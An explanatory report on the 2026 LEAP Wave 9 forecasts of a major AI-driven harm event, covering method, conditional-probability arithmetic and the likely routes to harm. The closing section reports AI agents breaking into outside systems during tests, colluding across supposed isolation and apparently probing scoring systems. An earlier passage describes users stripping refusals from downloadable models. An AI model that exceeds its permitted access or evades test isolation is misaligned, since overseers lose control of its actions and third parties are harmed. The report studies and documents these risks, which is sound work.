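# Expert and superforecaster estimates of major AI-driven harm by 2035

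## The forecasters and how their answers are summarised

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts) gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

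The institute calls an event that passes either threshold a major AI-driven harm event. It asked the question in May and June 2026, in the ninth round ("Wave 9") of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey of forecasts about AI that began in June 2025. The answers are judgements about possible events over the next quarter of a century, so it matters who gave them and how the institute summarised them.

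### How the panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute describes its mission as "advancing the science of forecasting for the public good". Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, whose earlier research helped to set the standard for scoring predictions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the survey's design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and list Craig Falls and the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy as funders.

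Surveys are planned roughly every month for at least three years, though only nine took place in the first twelve months. Each has five or six questions. Panelists see some background, any past figures, and the resolution criteria (the rules for deciding whether the event has happened). They then enter their forecast and explain it in writing. Over the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each and the median superforecaster spent 90.

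Most earlier surveys of AI researchers were run only once. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly and sometimes repeats questions, which makes it possible to distinguish changes in people's views from changes in who responded. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a Wave 1 question about AI's effect on society by 2040, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

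Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters earn half that, and members of the public earn $8 per survey. There are also prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations. The institute calculates the accuracy prizes with proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. A standard example is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 0.9, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse. The incentive to report honestly is probably weaker on a question that runs to 2050, because a forecaster who leans towards "no" could wait 24 years for the result.

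### The experts

The institute tried to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI, a wider group than AI researchers. The table shows where it looked for them, how many people in each group had completed at least one survey when LEAP published its first results in November 2025, and how many answered the second survey, according to LEAP's full report on that survey, *Wave 2* (2025).

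| Group | Main sources of candidates | Panel, November 2025 | Answered Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most-cited AI authors; authors of top-rated papers at leading conferences | 76 | 63 |
| AI industry staff | Contributors to frontier models; employees of heavily funded AI companies | 76 | 57 |
| Economists | Most-cited authors on AI and technology; a standing panel of US economists; conferences on the economics of AI | 68 | 60 |
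| Policy researchers | Research staff at institutions prominent in AI policy | 119 | 97 |
| **All experts** | | **339** | **277** |
| Superforecasters | A list that the forecasting company Good Judgment keeps | 60 | 58 |
| General public | Engaged participants in the institute's earlier studies | 1,400 | 1,022 |

Computer scientists made up 22% of the expert panel at launch and policy researchers 35%, so "the median expert" does not mean the median AI scientist. Many panel members are eminent. Of the 76 computer scientists, 41 are professors, and 20 of the 76 industry staff work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy researchers come from places such as Brookings, RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI. An economist who studies labour markets and a think-tank analyst both count as experts on a question about a cyberattack on a power grid, even if neither has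 special knowledge of power grids.

The institute's summary of Wave 9 includes no head count for any group and no separate figures for computer scientists or any other profession. Turnout in Wave 2 is a rough guide to the likely numbers. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between professions were small and rarely statistically significant in the first three waves, but those waves covered AI progress, scientific uses and adoption. Computer scientists and economists could agree on those topics and still disagree about accidents and attacks, so the finding is only partial evidence that the professions gave similar answers in Wave 9.

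The sample also depended on who accepted an invitation. The institute listed about 4,000 candidates across the four professions, most of whom never joined. It let invitees recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations. Referred candidates had to meet the criteria for one of the existing groups or pass a citation threshold, but this screening removed only seven of those who enrolled.

Respondents differed from invitees in two ways that could affect their estimates of risk. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 14% of invitees. This definition is broad and includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents.

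To correct for this, the institute weights the answers using raking, which adjusts how much each person counts until the panel matches the original list on age, experience, gender, education, continent and the two affiliations just mentioned. If laboratory staff make up 18% of the list and 8% of respondents, each of their answers counts a little more than double, before any other adjustment. The institute also gives the four professions equal weight, so the policy researchers' greater numbers don't give them more influence. In the first wave, weighting lowered the effective-altruism share to 12% and raised the laboratory share to 16%.

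Murphy and colleagues report that weighting left their main results unchanged. This is more reassuring for forecasts of AI progress than for forecasts of harm, where ties to effective altruism probably matter more. Weighting can also correct only for recorded traits. If economists who were more worried were also more willing to join, adjusting for age or employer would not remove the resulting bias.

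The public sample has a similar limit. The institute weights it to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party, but most members had already stuck with demanding studies lasting several weeks. They are probably more patient with forecasting questions than the average American.

### The superforecasters

Most of LEAP's superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the 2010s. The rest earned it by doing exceptionally well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The company that runs the site, Good Judgment, adds the site's best performers to the list from which the institute invited 67 people.

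The tournament asked mostly about geopolitics. Its best performers kept their lead over three consecutive years, which is good evidence of skill, since lucky forecasters would have slid back towards the average. But the questions covered short time spans. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. By comparison, the end of 2035 was nine and a half years away in June 2026. The selection also did not test knowledge of AI. Superforecasters are in the habit of estimating carefully, but it is unclear whether that habit helps with questions about events so far away.

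### Medians and quartiles

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are listed in order. If seven forecasters give an event probabilities of 5%, 20%, 35%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95%, the median is 60%, with three answers below it and three above. The lower and upper quartiles, here 20% and 80%, mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the list, so about half of the group lies between them. When answers are weighted, the median is the point with half of the total weight on each side.

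Extreme answers have little effect on a median. If the most alarmed forecaster moves from 95% to 99.9%, the median stays the same. But a median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. Seven people who all answered between 57% and 63% could have the same median as the scattered group above. In 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. The median for a major AI-driven harm event is 62%, which on its own doesn't rule out an equally wide spread.

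"Quartile" has a second use in these surveys. When the answer is a quantity or a date, the institute typically asks each person for three values, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. These values show how uncertain one person is, whereas the group's quartiles show how much people disagree. On the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's central estimate was 18%. A quarter of the experts gave a central estimate of 9% or lower and a quarter gave 30% or higher, while the typical expert's own range, from the first value to the third, was 9% to 28%. Disagreement and uncertainty are similar in size here, and across all the questions of this type in the first three waves, each accounted for about half of the total variation.

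Headline medians also leave out the forecasters' reasoning. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that, on the question of when AI would outperform superforecasters at forecasting, the institute's short post on Wave 5 lacked the nuance of its full report. The company has an obvious stake in that question, but the general caution is fair.

### Conditional forecasts and timing questions

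A conditional forecast is the probability of an event, assuming that something else is true. For example, a town might build a new bridge in 40 of 100 equally likely futures, and the bridge might open by 2036 in 20 of those 40. The chance that it opens by 2036 is then 20 out of 40, or 50%, if the town builds it, but 20 out of 100, or 20%, overall. Mistaking the conditional forecast for the overall chance would more than double the estimate. The even odds for 2035 in Wave 9 are a conditional forecast.

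Conditional forecasts can also be misread as claims about cause and effect. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw, because people who ask how the economy will do if a certain party wins usually want to know what the victory would cause, and a conditional forecast may not tell them. Rain is more likely on days when many people carry umbrellas, but the umbrellas don't cause it. The problem affects LEAP's questions about risk under slow or rapid AI progress, because a world with rapid progress may also differ from a slow one in other ways. It doesn't affect forecasts of when a harm event will happen, which assume only that the event happens before the deadline.

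Dates call for their own kind of question. Instead of asking for the probability in each year, the institute asks for the years by which the probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, often on the assumption that the event happens at all. Suppose a forecaster gives the bridge a 40% chance of opening before 2060 and, if it does open, names 2032, 2036 and 2045. Multiplying each conditional probability by 40% gives the plain one:

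| Bridge opens by | Chance if it opens before 2060 | Plain chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 25% | 10% |
| 2036 | 50% | 20% |
| 2045 | 75% | 30% |
| Before 2060 | 100% | 40% |

Wave 8 used this format for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel's experts would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median dates were 2039, 2050 and 2065. The implied overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%), so these forecasts do not mean that experts expect AGI by then. The overall chance passes 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

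The "about" is needed because the multiplication is exact for a single forecaster but only approximate for a group's medians. The person in the middle on one question may be nowhere near the middle on the next. For example, three forecasters might give the bridge a 90%, 60% and 20% chance of opening before 2060 and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of opening by 2036. The medians are 60% and 50%, which multiply to 30%. But multiplying each forecaster's own two answers gives 18%, 30% and 18%, with a median of 18%. The first method can give a higher or lower figure than the second, and calculating the difference requires each forecaster's pair of answers.

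## The 2026 question on major AI-driven harm and its answers

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel its question about major AI-driven harm. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

For many Wave 9 questions, including those on global catastrophe and cybercrime, the institute told panelists to assume slow or rapid AI progress. Its summary gives no such assumption for the harm figures, so they presumably reflect the pace each panelist expected.

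### The wording

The threshold of 50 deaths is much lower than the threshold of $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard of AI risks, launched by the institute in September 2026, that treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damage as equally severe. At that rate of $2.2 million per death, $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths, or about 900 times the number in the Wave 9 question.

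A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. By contrast, $100 billion is nearly five times the cybercrime losses the FBI reported for 2025. The institute's summary doesn't show how much of the 62% comes from each threshold, but a forecaster could give a high probability without expecting a national-scale disaster.

The summary paraphrases the question and leaves the resolution criteria to a fuller report on the LEAP website. This leaves several points open:

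- what makes an event "AI-driven", and who decides
- whether the deaths must all come from one incident, and how soon they must follow it
- whether indirect losses, such as lost business during a power cut, count as damage
- whether the $100 billion rises with inflation

The last point alone could matter a good deal over 24 years. If prices rise 2% a year and the threshold stays fixed, $100 billion at the end of 2050 will be worth about $61 billion in 2026 money.

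Details like these can decide how a question resolves. Wave 9 also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the suspension didn't count under the criteria because Anthropic had already released the models.

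Panelists can also interpret the same criteria differently. In its analysis of the Wave 2 question on the Millennium Prize Problems, LEAP found that people with high forecasts broadly interpreted the requirement that AI "substantially assist" in a solution. Some counted any meaningful speedup of joint work by humans and AI. People with low forecasts tended to require more, and one pointed out that the criteria called for a contribution that humans probably couldn't have made without AI. The panel divided in much the same way over which drugs count as "AI-discovered". If panelists also interpreted "AI-driven" differently in Wave 9, part of the gap between high and low answers comes from disagreement about what the phrase means.

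The institute has had trouble paraphrasing its own questions before. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal argued that panelists had probably misunderstood an earlier question about AI progress because it was long and complicated and didn't remind them what they were forecasting. The institute changed its report to reflect what it had actually asked, but maintained that its main findings still held. This is a reason to read the Wave 9 summary carefully, since the meaning of the timing answers depends on a few words.

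### The answers

The groups that were more hopeful about AI gave higher probabilities of a major AI-driven harm event. The median was 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. A few weeks earlier, in Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. About 70% of superforecasters expected a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. The two sets of answers are compatible, because a technology can kill 50 people in one accident and still do far more good than harm.

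Expectations about the speed of progress are a better match. Wave 8 respondents also forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. People who expect capable AI sooner also expect it to be in use for more of the years before 2050, with more chances to cause serious harm. With only three groups, though, the match could be a coincidence.

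The summary includes no quartiles for the harm question. Opinions could be as divided as they were on the Millennium Prize question, which had a similar median for 2040. On that question, a tenth of the experts said 10% or less and another tenth said 95% or more, according to LEAP.

The next survey, Wave 10, ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and doesn't appear to have repeated the question. It covered deaths from disease, life expectancy, economic growth, the value people place on AI and life satisfaction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. When the institute launched its risk dashboard in September, it was still using Wave 9 for the panel's view of catastrophic risk. The dashboard's own forecasts come from four AI models and can't be used to update the 62%, because they include the total harm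 from AI-related incidents rather than the chance of a single event above a threshold.

### The chances by 2031 and 2035

Experts and superforecasters gave the same timing answers. If a major AI-driven harm event happens, they saw a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these figures by each group's probability for 2050 gives the plain chances:

| Event happens by | Chance if it happens by 2050 | Plain chance, experts | Plain chance, superforecasters |
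|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 25% | 16% | 18% |
| 2035 | 50% | 31% | 35% |
| 2050 | 100% | 62% | 70% |

The experts' figures imply a 31% chance of the event happening by 2035 (0.62 × 0.50), a 31% chance of it happening between 2036 and 2050, and a 38% chance of it not happening by the 2050 deadline.

Both groups' answers put the chance of a major harm event by 2035 below 50%. The experts' answers imply a 69% chance that none will have happened by then, and the superforecasters' answers imply 65%. The experts' unconditional chance reaches 50% when their conditional chance reaches 81%, because 0.62 × 0.81 is about 0.50. The summary includes no date for that. If the yearly risk is steady from 2036 to 2050, the experts' unconditional chance reaches 50% around the start of 2044 and the superforecasters' around the start of 2041.

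Reaching the end of 2035 without a major harm event would also not refute the forecast. The experts' answers would still imply a 45% chance of one in the following 15 years (31 of the 69 possible futures with no event by 2035), and the superforecasters' answers would imply a 54% chance.

The summary doesn't report when the public expects such an event. If the public shared the experts' view of the timing, its overall estimate of the chance by 2035 would be about 18%.

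### What the condition and the dates mean

These calculations depend on three interpretations of the summary. One is that the 2031 figure is conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute introduces the 2035 figure with "Conditional on a major AI-driven harm event occurring", but omits this condition from the next sentence, about 2031, so a reader could easily take "one-in-four" as an unconditional probability.

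If the 2031 figure were unconditional, the experts would be giving a 25% chance of major AI-driven harm by the end of 2031 and only 31% by the end of 2035. The yearly risk would be about 5% until 2031, fall to about 2% for four years and then return to about 4%. It is hard to see why experts would expect a lull in the early 2030s. The institute also tends to ask for the 25%, 50% and 75% dates together, on a single assumption, so the 2031 figure is very probably conditional too.

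The calculations also assume that "occurring" means occurring by the end of 2050. If the phrase in the summary instead means occurring at any time, the plain chance by 2035 would be higher than 31%. For example, an expert who sees a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and an 80% chance of one eventually would put the plain chance by 2035 at half of 80%, or 40%. Someone certain that the event would happen eventually would put it at 50%.

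The second of these cases is hard to believe. It would mean a 50% chance by 2035 and only another 12 percentage points over the next 15 years. The yearly risk would be almost 10% from 2032 to 2035 and then drop below 2%. The typical expert seems unlikely to hold that view, though a forecaster who expected safety measures to catch up quickly might.

The format of an earlier question also favours the 2050 deadline. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in Wave 8, it requested the year "if such a scenario occurs", and that scenario most naturally includes the 2100 deadline. If the institute built the Wave 9 question in the same way, 31% is the right product; otherwise it is too low.

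The last interpretation is that "by 2035" means by the end of 2035. The summary specifies the end of the year only for 2050. But in Wave 8 the institute described a similar date as "2030 or earlier", which includes all of 2030, and Wave 9 probably follows the same convention. If "by 2035" meant before 2035 began, the plain chance would still be 31% but would cover one year less.

### Why the product of two medians is approximate

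Even when read correctly, 31% may not be the probability the median expert would have given for 2035. In the earlier example of three forecasters and a bridge, multiplying the medians gave 30%, but the median of the forecasters' unconditional probabilities was 18%. The forecaster who thought the bridge least likely to open also expected it to open soonest if it did.

If the same answers are paired so that whoever thinks the bridge most likely also expects it soonest, the pairs become 20% and 20%, 60% and 50%, and 90% and 90%. Multiplying each pair gives plain chances of 4%, 30% and 81%. Their median is 30%, the same as the product of the two medians, 60% and 50%. Multiplying medians always works when the forecasters fall in the same order on both answers, because the same person is then in the middle both times.

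There is some reason to expect roughly the same order in Wave 9. A forecaster who believes the risk is the same every year and gives a 20% chance by 2050 should name early 2038 as the date by which the chance reaches half that, or 10%. If she gives 90% by 2050, she should name late 2032 as the date by which it reaches 45%, because an event with such a high yearly risk will probably happen soon. More worried forecasters would then tend to name earlier dates. But some people may think serious harm is almost certain but still far off, perhaps because they expect companies to adopt AI slowly in power grids and hospitals.

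The error from multiplying the medians may be modest even if panelists' two answers are unrelated. In a hypothetical panel, the answers for 2050 are 20%, 40%, 62%, 80% and 95%, and the conditional answers for 2035 are 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%. If every combination is equally common, the median unconditional chance for 2035 is 26%, compared with 31% from multiplying the medians. Without each panelist's pair of answers, "about three in ten" is a fairer description of the experts' view than "31%".

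### The chance per year

The forecasts for 2035 and 2050 cover periods of very different length, so they are easier to compare as yearly chances. If the risk in each year is r, given that no event has happened yet, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. The experts' 31% forecast for 2035 leaves a 69% chance of no event over the period from the survey to the end of 2035, which is about 9.6 years. Solving (1 − r)^9.6 = 0.69 gives a risk of 3.8% a year. The same calculation for 2050, with 24.6 years and a 38% chance of no event, gives 3.9%.

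The experts' two main figures fit a constant risk of just under 4% a year, or about one major harm event every 25 years. The superforecasters' forecasts imply an annual risk of 4.4% to 2035 and 4.8% to 2050. The public's estimate of 35% by 2050 corresponds to 1.7% a year, or one event in almost 60 years.

The panel's choice of 2035 need not mean that it expects some dangerous development in the early 2030s. A constant risk that adds up to 62% by 2050 produces nearly the same date, reaching half of that total, 31%, in late 2035. The halfway date comes before the middle of the period because the question is about the first major harm event, and by the 2040s there is a good chance that it has already happened.

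The 2031 figure complicates this a little. Splitting the period at each date the institute reports gives these yearly chances, again assuming that no event has happened yet:

| Period | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to 2031 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 3.9% | 5.0% |

Both groups seem to expect a somewhat lower risk in the next few years and a peak in the early 2030s. The peak is too small to support a firm conclusion, since panelists probably gave whole years and the summary reports only medians. If the experts' 25% date had been 2030 instead of 2031, their yearly chance would be 3.6% up to that date and 4.0% from then until 2035, and the peak would almost disappear. Reading "by 2035" as the start of that year raises the experts' average yearly chance up to that date only slightly, from 3.8% to 4.2%.

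The experts may expect the danger to rise as AI systems become more capable and more widely used, even though the overall rate they forecast is steady. Each forecaster is uncertain about what kind of world this is, and that uncertainty can hide a rising risk.

For example, suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that safeguards will prevent any major harm event before 2051. If they don't work, she thinks the risk will be about 6% a year through 2035 and 10% a year after that. Her overall forecasts are then 31% by 2035 and 62% by 2050, the same as the panel's. As the years pass without a major harm event, she becomes more confident that the safeguards work, and over the whole period this roughly offsets the growing danger if they don't. Her overall yearly risk ranges from about 2% to almost 6%, but it averages just under 4% both through 2035 and afterward.

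## Why most forecasters think such an event is likely

A risk of just under 4% a year can come from several dangers combined. Forecasters most often had infrastructure errors and cyberattacks in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute lists autonomous or AI-assisted military systems next, and transport accidents and deliberate weaponization by people rank lower.

This ranking shows which routes forecasters considered most likely to produce the event, but it gives no probability for any of them. The categories also overlap, since a criminal who uses AI to shut down a hospital's network is both carrying out a cyberattack and weaponizing AI.

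### Errors in critical infrastructure

Industrial engineers have used machine learning for years. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other US and allied agencies, describes its current uses. Close to the machinery, operators use predictive models to look for early signs of equipment failure, and some modern controllers run small models that balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly used on the business network. According to CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, AI can improve forecasts of electricity demand from minutes to days ahead, which helps grid operators schedule reserves before a spike.

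An error in one of these models could cause a blackout without any attacker. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, gives the example of a predictive model that misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and disconnects whole regions to protect the grid. Its analyst Wam Voster suggests the cause could be as small as "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". Gartner predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. It sells advice on such problems and gives no track record for the prediction, so the example is more useful than the predicted date.

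Human operators should catch many of these errors, but CISA and its partners list several reasons why they might not. A model can become less accurate as a plant changes and the incoming data stops resembling its training data. False alarms distract staff. Operators who rely on the model may overlook problems it fails to detect, and they may lose the skill of running the equipment by hand. A model that nobody can interpret makes a fault harder to find, which lengthens the outage.

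A long outage can kill people who depend on electrical medical equipment, heating, cooling or clean water. If it affected five million people, one death per 100,000 of them would be enough to reach 50. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that $100 billion in damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about $143 in damage per person per day. The estimate is for attacks, but an accidental blackout of the same size should cost about as much.

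### Cyberattacks

AI can make cyberattacks more damaging by increasing the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the share of attempts that succeed, or the damage from each success. These factors multiply, so if AI raised each by 50%, expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴).

Attackers are already using AI. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites security analyses in which AI companies found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in their operations. The RAND Forecasting Initiative describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out roughly 80–90% of an espionage campaign. It also cites a survey in which half of respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. Victims can't always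 tell whether an attacker used AI, so that figure is probably rough.

Wave 9 panelists who expected high cybercrime losses argued that AI gives attackers the advantage, since old systems and human behaviour remain easy to exploit. Losses reported to the FBI had already doubled, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. But these totals combine thousands of separate frauds, and the harm question is about single events.

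A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, can cause enormous damage in a single attack. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models how AI could help attackers build data-destroying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. Worms are dangerous partly because they can spread quickly. ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* reports that experts would expect a global malware outbreak to reach 5% of potential targets within a week, and that they considered 12 hours extreme but possible. If a worm disabled 100 million computers at an average cost of $1,000 each, the damage would come to $100 billion.

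The power grid is another possible target. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* summarises a scenario from Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge in which hackers leave 93 million Americans without power and cause losses of up to a trillion dollars. That is ten times GovAI's $100 billion figure for a similar number of people, perhaps because the power stays off for longer. Even the attack GovAI describes would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record. GovAI says nobody has come close because attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets.

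Killing 50 people would take much less. After Anthropic's espionage disclosure, one security expert told Axios in February 2026 that it was "a very small step" to ask a model to find vulnerable hospitals and take them offline. Ambulances would then travel further, and some patients would miss urgent treatment. Four or five extra deaths at each of a dozen hospitals would bring the total to about 50.

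### Military systems

Military AI can kill on a large scale while working as its designers intended. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) points out that no malfunction or misuse is necessary when harm is the purpose. Her examples include weapons that use computer vision or AI-based guidance, and AI that analyses intelligence to choose targets. She notes reports that forces have used such systems in recent conflicts involving Ukraine and Israel.

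The threshold of 50 deaths isn't high in a war. A targeting system might mislabel an apartment block as a command post, and an officer with a long list of targets and little time might approve the strike. An automated air-defence system could mistake an airliner for a missile. Reaching the $100 billion threshold would probably take a wider failure, such as a false warning that starts or escalates a conflict.

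Panelists didn't rank this route first, even though a strike can easily kill 50 people. They may have doubted that a death in war would count as AI-driven when a commander gave the order, or that armies would reveal AI's role.

### Transport accidents

An accident that killed 50 people would more likely involve a train, a ferry or an aircraft, or a fault shared by many vehicles, because a single driverless car is very unlikely to kill that many. Conventional software has already contributed to accidents on this scale. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automated flight-control system that relied on a single sensor, and it contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. If a learned model controlled part of an aircraft or a signalling network, every copy could have the same error, undetected until an unusual situation exposed it.

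Such an accident could happen without a more advanced chatbot. Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, and found only a weak link between a model's capabilities and the risk of harm. Many cases involved systems built for a single task. This matters for the 2050 forecast because a slowdown in frontier AI would leave much of the risk from transport and infrastructure in place.

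### Deliberate weaponization

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, computer scientist Stephen Casper discusses how an AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen. He thinks "something's eventually going to happen" and that trends suggest credible risks within a year or two, if not already. He and his co-authors count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is a lower bar than LEAP's, especially for damage.

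Casper's argument is mainly about the spread of models that anyone can download. Companies can monitor people who use a model on their servers and block dangerous requests, but they lose that control once they release the model for download. Users can then train away its refusals for at most a few thousand dollars. Casper says a search of the model-sharing site Hugging Face turns up about 15,000 models that users have altered in this way. He estimates that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so any dangerous ability a closed model has today could soon be available to almost anyone.

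*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports numerical estimates for biological weapons from a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

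If those rates stayed constant from June 2026 to the end of 2050, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 7% at the lower rate and 31% at the higher one. An epidemic of that size would far exceed the LEAP threshold for deaths, and smaller attacks are presumably more likely. But 31% is probably too high as a forecast, since it assumes that nobody reduces the risk in 24 years. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. LEAP's forecasters placed deliberate weaponization in the lower tier, which suggests many of them expect such measures to help, or doubt that enough people would attempt an attack.

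### How small yearly risks add up

The total probability by 2050 can be high even if each of these routes is unlikely in any given year. Suppose that 1,000 infrastructure operators rely on AI for something important, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an AI error that kills 50 people. Almost every operator would go a whole career without such a disaster, but the chance of at least one among them would be about 1% a year.

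The table applies the same reasoning to all five routes. The yearly chances are illustrative and don't come from the panel.

| Route | Chance per year | Chance by end of 2035 | Chance by end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure errors | 1.0% | 9% | 22% |
| Cyberattacks | 1.0% | 9% | 22% |
| Military systems | 0.8% | 7% | 18% |
| Transport accidents | 0.5% | 5% | 12% |
| Deliberate weaponization | 0.5% | 5% | 12% |
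| **At least one** | **3.7%** | **31%** | **61%** |

The bottom row is 100% minus the product of the chances of avoiding each kind of event. For a single year, this is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.992 × 0.995 × 0.995), or about 3.7%. Compounded to the end of 2050, it is 61%, almost the same as the median expert's 62%. A forecaster can therefore reach the panel's answer without thinking that any one kind of event is more likely than not.

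The result depends heavily on the yearly chances used. Halving them all would lower the total by 2050 to 37%, close to the public's 35%, and doubling them would raise it to 85%. There is little data for choosing between these cases, because the events are rare or haven't happened yet.

The calculation also assumes that a disaster through one route doesn't change the chance of a disaster through another. But the same few companies supply models to many sectors, so one flaw could cause trouble in several places at once. Disasters would then cluster in the same years, leaving more years with none. In the extreme case, infrastructure errors and cyberattacks would always cause disasters in the same years, and the less likely disasters would occur only in those years. The combined risk would then be 1% a year, or 22% by 2050. The true figure is probably much closer to 61%, since a targeting error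 in a war has little to do with a faulty update at a water company.

Independence between years is the more doubtful assumption, since safeguards that work would make every year safer. If the combined risk is equally likely to be 1% or 6.5% a year, the average is still about 3.7%, but the chance by 2050 is 22% in the first case and 81% in the second. Those average to 51%, ten percentage points lower than the total that assumes independence.

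Growing use of AI, however, makes such an event more likely. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, and that adoption is still below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Precautions may not keep pace. The World Economic Forum found that roughly a third of organisations have no process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them. When panelists discussed much larger catastrophes, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would raise the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt.

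### The 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, a month after the survey closed, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software itself. The Greek news site insider.gr, citing Bloomberg, reports that the break-in happened during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. In August, the research group METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked, and the only known harm was the intrusion itself.

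Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Other cases followed. According to the Harvard Gazette, agents built by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic broke into hundreds of systems belonging to companies and governments in Australia and the United States during the year. The Australian systems included the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Gazette reports no deaths or financial losses from any company's agents, and describes the first big AI-enabled tragedy as still to come.

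Panelists couldn't have taken any of these disclosures into account. Anthropic's faulty tests began in April, so some of the break-ins had probably happened before the panel answered, but the public didn't know about them until 30 July.

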